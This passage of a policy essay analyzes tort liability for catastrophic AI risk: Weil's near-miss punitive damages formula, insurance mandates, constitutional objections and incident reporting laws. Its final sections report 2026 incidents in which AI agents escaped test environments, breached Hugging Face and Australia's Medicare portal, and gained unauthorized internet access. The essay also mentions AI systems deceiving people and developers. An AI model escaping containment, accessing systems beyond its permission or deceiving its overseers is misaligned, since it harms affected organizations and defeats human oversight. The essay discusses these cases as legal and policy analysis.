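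Weil probably intends a wider average. He told AXRP that he would compare the plaintiff's injury with a generic harm the system might have caused. If all 100 participants had half the elasticity of those other possible harms, each would receive $10 million and the developer would pay $1 billion.

The hardest number to estimate is N. In the post on his formula, Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and running two sets of tests for each. One set would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, and the other the chance that it would do it if it could. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum for N, since the list would be incomplete. He insists that the testers should not revise their probabilities because an injury has occurred, since the developer could not have known about it. In the interview he is less strict, and would let juries learn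 something from how the system failed. That is reasonable but risky, because Kneer and Machery found that people who read about a bad result tend to think it was more likely all along. A jury's estimate of N could therefore reintroduce some of the luck that Weil's definition excludes.

### How much luck the formula removes

Weil defends his proposal as a way to improve incentives. He says in the post that "we got lucky" with the clinical trial, and in the interview he notes that courts punish attempted murder more severely than ordinary assault. He does not mention moral luck in either, so the comparison with Fate and Fortune is not his.

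On Weil's figures, the developer pays $2.01 billion when the trial injures 100 people. If it had injured only one, that person would have received the whole $2 billion in punitive damages, and the developer's bill would have fallen by less than 1 percent. So luck in how many people get hurt has little effect on what the developer owes. But if someone had noticed the deception before anyone took the drug, the developer would have owed nothing. The first injury therefore costs it a little over $2 billion under Weil's proposal, compared with $100,000 under ordinary tort law.

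Requiring an injury also affects incentives. Suppose ten developers each deploy a system that creates a $2 billion risk, and each has a one in ten chance of a near miss like the clinical trial. If one of them has a near miss and pays $2 billion in punitive damages, the award covers a tenth of the $20 billion of risk that the ten created. Before anyone knew which developer would have the near miss, each expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Adding the $200 million that each stood to lose in an actual catastrophe brings the total to $400 million, a fifth of the harm it should have taken into account.

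Whether the formula corrects this shortfall depends on what CT means, which Weil leaves unclear. He first defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm. Later he writes that estimating it is "really just a matter of" working out how much harm the system has actually done. His figures for the clinical trial fit the second meaning, since he divides the $2 billion among only the people who were hurt. The two meanings give very different awards in the ten-developer case, because a one in ten chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million.

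| | CT is harm actually done | CT is harm expected beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $10 million | $1 million |
| Punitive damages for each of 100 victims | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive damages after a near miss | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Each developer's expected punitive damages | $200 million | $2 billion |

Each developer expects to pay for the full risk it creates only if damages are based on the harm expected beforehand. Weil seems to have this measure in mind elsewhere. *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable amount. In the ten-developer case, a near miss has a 10 percent chance and a catastrophe 0.2 percent, so there are 50 near misses for every catastrophe. A fiftieth of $1 trillion is $20 billion, the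 same award as in the right-hand column. The left-hand column comes close to the right-hand one only if a near miss is almost certain. Weil told AXRP that his proposal needs a high probability of a near miss from a given system before any catastrophe, which would make the choice between the columns matter less.

The better incentives make a developer's liability depend more on luck. With CT fixed beforehand, the formula multiplies every dollar of compensation by 2,000, so the number of people injured matters again. Punitive damages would be $200 million if a trial hurt one person and $20 billion if it hurt 100. One developer would also pay for the risks that all ten created. An economist can accept this, as before, because the expected payments are right. Anyone who thought $5 million was too much for Fate's glance will object to this even more than to ordinary tort law.

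The proposal also works only if a developer that has a near miss can pay the award. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $200 billion, twice what the developer is worth, and the judgment-proof problem would return. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his mechanism fails for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

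Developers might even make warning shots rarer on purpose. In a comment on his summary, Weil worries that they could eliminate the small injuries without doing much about the catastrophic risk, and he relies on elasticity to prevent this. How CT is defined matters at least as much. If CT is the harm actually done, a developer that halves its chance of a near miss also halves its expected punitive damages, even if catastrophe remains just as likely. Its expected punitive damages stay the same if CT is the harm expected beforehand, because the award doubles when the chance of a near miss halves.

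### Charging for the risk through insurance

Weil's insurance mandate comes closest to charging all ten developers. In the version he described in his 2024 essay, a developer could not deploy a potentially dangerous system without liability coverage that increased with the system's capabilities. The developer would have to find an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy, or raise enough money from investors to insure itself. Weil hopes that insurers will be more cautious than developers who don't take the risk seriously.

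If a policy covered the $20 billion award, and each developer had a one in ten chance of owing it, a fair premium would be $2 billion. All ten developers would pay this whether or not their systems hurt anyone, and the $20 billion in premiums would cover the one award. A risk-based fund would have much the same result, except that public officials rather than insurers would estimate the risks. Insurance still depends on liability, because an insurer that will never have to pay a claim has no reason to charge for one. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments on the state's draft AI policy report, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance alone probably would not make companies bear their own costs.

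Compulsory insurance can also make injurers less careful. In Shavell's model, injurers who must buy full coverage take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and adjust the premium. If insurers can't, the injurers take no care, because they no longer have anything to lose. He gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant, and then skimps on training that its insurer cannot check. A later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005), adds that insurance requirements can keep out firms with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile. An AI insurer could easily confirm that a developer had run a safety test, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone had taken the results seriously.

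A more basic legal obstacle is that many states restrict insurance for punitive damages. According to the reinsurer TransRe (2023), some prohibit it so that the punishment falls on the wrongdoer and deters a repeat. The insurer Chubb used a federal study of awards made in 2001 to estimate that only 3 percent of punitive awards arose in places with no restriction. If the policy could cover only compensatory damages, the fair premium in the ten-developer case would be $1 million instead of $2 billion, and the policy would exclude almost all of the catastrophic risk. The reason for the prohibition is weaker here, since Weil's awards would fall on careful developers as well as reckless ones and would charge them for risk. A legislature that adopted his proposal would still have to permit the insurance explicitly.

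Insurers would also have to be willing to sell this coverage. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that, as he understood it, existing policies covered at most about $10 billion, half of the award in the example. His paper had assumed coverage could reach $1 trillion. Insurers have since been reducing AI coverage for ordinary businesses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

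Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest raising money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors would put money into a fund and lose some or all of it if a defined AI disaster occurred. Developers would pay them 10 to 14 percent of the fund each year, and a developer with better safety practices would pay less. Like a premium, this would charge developers for risk before any injury occurs. But Reti and Weil estimate that five major developers paying $10 million a year each would support a fund of only $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.05 percent of a $1 trillion loss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a reply to Weil's original paper, proposes that the government provide the coverage and charge developers according to their risk.

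Weil now expects less from the insurance mandate. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that insurers will accurately price the "insurable layer" of reasonably likely harms, but that extreme, very unlikely catastrophes will barely affect premiums. An insurer, like a developer, is judgment-proof against a loss larger than its capital. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, and he still wants punitive damages for near misses. The mandate and the punitive damages would work best together. An insurer has little reason to charge for a catastrophe that it expects would bankrupt it, but it would have to charge for a $20 billion near-miss award if it had agreed to cover one and had the capital to pay.

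## Objections to the proposal, and how it would apply to the AI incidents of 2026

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that Weil's proposed punitive damages might violate the Due Process Clause and would require a change in doctrine across all of tort law. Weil replies that state courts and legislatures both have the power to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for such damages, even in cases of ordinary negligence or strict liability.

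Some plaintiffs might not need the proposed change. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a dangerous release by saying it had no way to reduce the risk. Conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk already counts as recklessness. A developer that has publicly warned of catastrophe would also struggle to deny knowing of the danger.

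State courts cannot change the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In Weil's clinical trial example, limiting punitive damages to nine times compensation would give each participant $900,000 instead of $20 million. The developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion risk. *TXO* supports Weil's proposal only a little, because the potential loss Justice Stevens considered in that case was the plaintiff's own.

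*Philip Morris* is a bigger obstacle, because nearly all of the $2 billion is expected harm to people outside the lawsuit, which a jury may not punish directly. Weil could reply that the majority was partly protecting the company's chance to dispute each of those people's cases. Since the catastrophe hasn't happened, there are no individual cases to dispute, and the developer could still contest its probability. But the majority also objected to guesswork, and Weil's jury would have to guess how many people would be hurt and how badly.

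A narrower argument might survive the decision. The participants are also members of the public, so if the catastrophe would have killed them, the potential harm to each plaintiff includes the plaintiff's own death. A court that valued a life at $10 million would then compare a $20 million award with $10 million of potential harm, a ratio of only 2 to 1. The argument is weak on probability, because TXO set out to cause the loss that Stevens counted, whereas the developer ran a 0.2 percent risk of something it did not intend.

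A court applying current law would probably cut the award. Legislation would remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional problem, since due process binds legislatures too. A civil penalty would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if the legislature set it in proportion to the risk and had the state collect it.

### Who estimates the risk

Trout also objects that courts would estimate catastrophic risk ad hoc, and that their estimates would vary widely and leave out much of the available information. He suspects that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that every program for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of that risk, and that regulators have to make theirs before any system has failed, whereas a jury would know how the system failed and would hear experts from both sides.

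Weil is right that regulators face the same uncertainty as juries, but regulators can often answer an easier question. To justify a $500 million safeguard that halves the risk, a regulator needs to conclude only that the expected harm exceeds $1 billion. A jury has to decide whether that harm is $2 billion or $20 billion, because the damages the developer pays depend on the figure.

Plaintiffs may also have trouble finding experts. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models. He would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. That would make it easier to prove negligence, but a plaintiff seeking Weil's damages would still need an expert to estimate N, the expected harm from uninsurable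 catastrophes.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan notes that test results can help a plaintiff prove both that a product caused an injury and that its maker knew of the risk. Weil's formula would discourage testing further, because N depends on the information the developer had. A test that raised the estimated chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would double N from $1 billion to $2 billion. Courts could instead ask what the developer would have known if it had tested properly, but they would then have to estimate what those tests would have shown.

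### Missing near misses and oversized awards

Weil concedes that his proposal fails if near misses are unlikely, and developers might make them unlikely without reducing the larger risk. The developer in his example could stop using its system for clinical trials without addressing the system's tendency to deceive people.

Weil's elasticity term makes this tactic less profitable, because preventing an injury with a low elasticity saves the developer only a small award. But unless someone suffers another injury with a higher elasticity, the developer also pays little for the catastrophic risk and so has little incentive to reduce it.

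The awards could also far overcompensate the people who receive them. A participant who collects $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury is far better off than one who escaped injury, and people who knew this might take less care to avoid being hurt. According to its abstract, Weil's original paper discusses legislation to divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Several states already take a share of some punitive awards.

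If the fund took 90 percent, each participant would receive $2.1 million at trial, including compensation, while the developer would still pay $20.1 million. Both sides would be better off settling for $5 million, and the fund would get nothing unless it could also claim a share of settlements. If all 100 participants settled for that amount, the developer would pay $500 million, about a quarter of what Weil intended. The fund could discourage such settlements by taking a smaller share, but that would bring back the windfall.

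### Negligence and very large harms

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main basis of liability, partly because Shavell found that it gives judgment-proof injurers more reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt after a $1 trillion disaster has nothing more to lose from a $5 trillion one.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among safety regimes. The first two rows of the table give his figures, and the others follow from them. The last two rows also assume a one in ten chance of a near miss under each regime.

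| | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Total cost to society | $2.01 billion | $1.05 billion | $400 million |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million |
| With near-miss awards equal to the expected harm | $260 million | $175 million | $225 million |
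| With near-miss awards ten times as large | $560 million | $575 million | $405 million |

Society does best under the comprehensive regime, but strict liability alone leads the developer to choose the basic one. Negligence does better if courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. If courts require the comprehensive regime, it is cheaper for the developer to stay with the basic one and be negligent.

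Weil's damages do more than either rule to make the developer careful. Awards equal to the expected harm lead it to choose the advanced regime. Larger awards, which correct for the 90% chance that no near miss occurs, lead it to choose the comprehensive one. These larger awards would bankrupt the developer under the two weaker regimes, but under the comprehensive regime it would owe $2 billion, which it could pay. These results depend on near misses being common enough and juries estimating the risk accurately.

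Ramakrishnan doubts that any kind of liability can deal with harms this large. A developer waiting for a ruinous judgment might take even bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive, and a near-miss award of several billion dollars could have the same effect on a weak company. He suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages against developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms or to hire independent auditors. But a plaintiff would still have to win a tort case first. Ramakrishnan concludes that AI companies need regulation before anyone gets hurt.

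### Three incidents from 2026

According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, adds that OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The agents had also breached several other services. The data they are known to have taken, answers to a test of hacking ability, was fairly harmless.

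Hugging Face's main loss may therefore be the cost of investigating and securing its systems. Ramakrishnan considers a nearly identical case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything and the company spends heavily to protect itself. He concludes that tort law offers no remedy, citing a 2003 California decision that unwanted emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged nor impaired the computers. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims recover response costs, but it targets intentional intrusions and rules out suits over negligently designed software. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could draw on the Act to create a new duty of care for AI developers.

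Porcaro thinks the existing rule for ultrahazardous activities can be used to decide who should pay. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for legal changes that would make AI companies legally responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines the framework he presented in February, which had the same three parts as his 2024 proposal: strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness, but its investigation costs would not become a kind of damage that tort law covers.

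If a court allowed the claim, Weil's formula would suit this case well. A jury would have to estimate the chance, as it stood before the test began, that agents able to break out would cause a catastrophe. Better containment would have reduced both that risk and the risk of the actual breach, so the elasticity would be high. If the jury put N at $2 billion and Hugging Face, as the only plaintiff, proved $2 million in costs, Hugging Face would receive the whole $2 billion in punitive damages. OpenAI would owe nothing if the court ruled, on a technical point about economic loss, that investigation costs did not count as damage.

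In the second incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government could claim its response costs, but would face the same difficulty as Hugging Face. Patients would have a claim only if the agent had reached their records. Since 2025, Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving damage, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. The statute also caps awards for distress and punishment.

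The jury would again have to put a monetary value on the danger of an agent entering systems it had no permission to use. The harm from exposing health records would be serious, but a large company could pay for much of it, so most of that harm would belong in ordinary compensation and not in N. The three-month delay suggests a more conventional reason for punitive damages, which is that some breaches may never come to light. If only one in four did, Polinsky and Shavell would multiply damages by four. An Australian court might also struggle to collect from an American company with few assets in Australia. Weil acknowledges this problem and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

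In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Unless the model did damage that has not come to light, it injured nobody outside OpenAI. The incident was therefore a harmless near miss with no plaintiff and no compensable loss, so Weil's formula cannot produce an award.

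Yet a jury might have put a higher price on this risk than on the other two, since OpenAI considered it serious enough to stop work on its strongest models. The pause was expensive but voluntary. If the model had deleted $50,000 worth of a stranger's files before anyone noticed, the company could have owed billions under Weil's proposal.

These incidents are also relevant to the objection that catastrophes may come without warning. LawAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks of one another in the summer. Warnings of this kind of danger are evidently not rare, but few seem to have caused an injury that would support a tort claim.

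Other proposals would impose liability only after much greater harm. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their systems caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the three incidents appears to have come close to these thresholds. The bill would make it easier for victims to recover damages after a disaster, but it would charge developers nothing for a near miss.

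### Routes that do not wait for a catastrophe

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), although experts told reporters that American law may not cover rogue agents. Some states have begun to require incident reports instead. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026).

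Even these laws depend partly on harm. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or other actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Whether the September incident would qualify depends on how the model got its access.

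The fines punish companies for breaking rules, such as the duty to report, so a developer that reports promptly pays nothing for the danger it created. A $1 million fine is also only 0.05 percent of the $2 billion risk in Weil's example. The reports are more useful, because regulators, insurers and juries could use them to estimate how often systems escape control. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate serious incidents, because the companies' voluntary reports have been insufficient. Such a power would also weaken companies' incentive to avoid looking for dangers.

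Plaintiffs can also sue to stop the activity itself. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

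The nonprofits do not have to show that a catastrophe has occurred, but California's unfair competition statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, which is much easier to prove than a physical injury. Halting development altogether is a drastic remedy, however, and a judge who thought the risk was real but worth taking under stricter conditions might refuse to order it.

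Under Trout's alternative, every developer above a certain level of computing power would pay the government a fee before each training run. The fee would be based on the risk of disasters too large to insure. The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it was. If the fee equaled the expected harm, each of the ten developers in the earlier example would pay $2 billion whether or not its system injured anyone, so outcome luck would not affect the fee.

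To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts give their own estimates and predict what the others will say, and the method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest will earn the most by being honest themselves. Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees down, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

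The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its three layers: private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. Weil opposes copying this system for AI because developers would no longer bear the risk of the largest disasters. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a similar concern, that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits.

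The objection is weaker against Trout's scheme, because the scheme's fees would rise with the risk. Trout himself criticizes the nuclear program for basing its fees on each plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully. A greater problem is that honest experts can still misjudge the risk of a disaster that has never happened. If they overestimated the risk tenfold, each developer would owe $20 billion per training run, and many companies would have to stop building frontier models.
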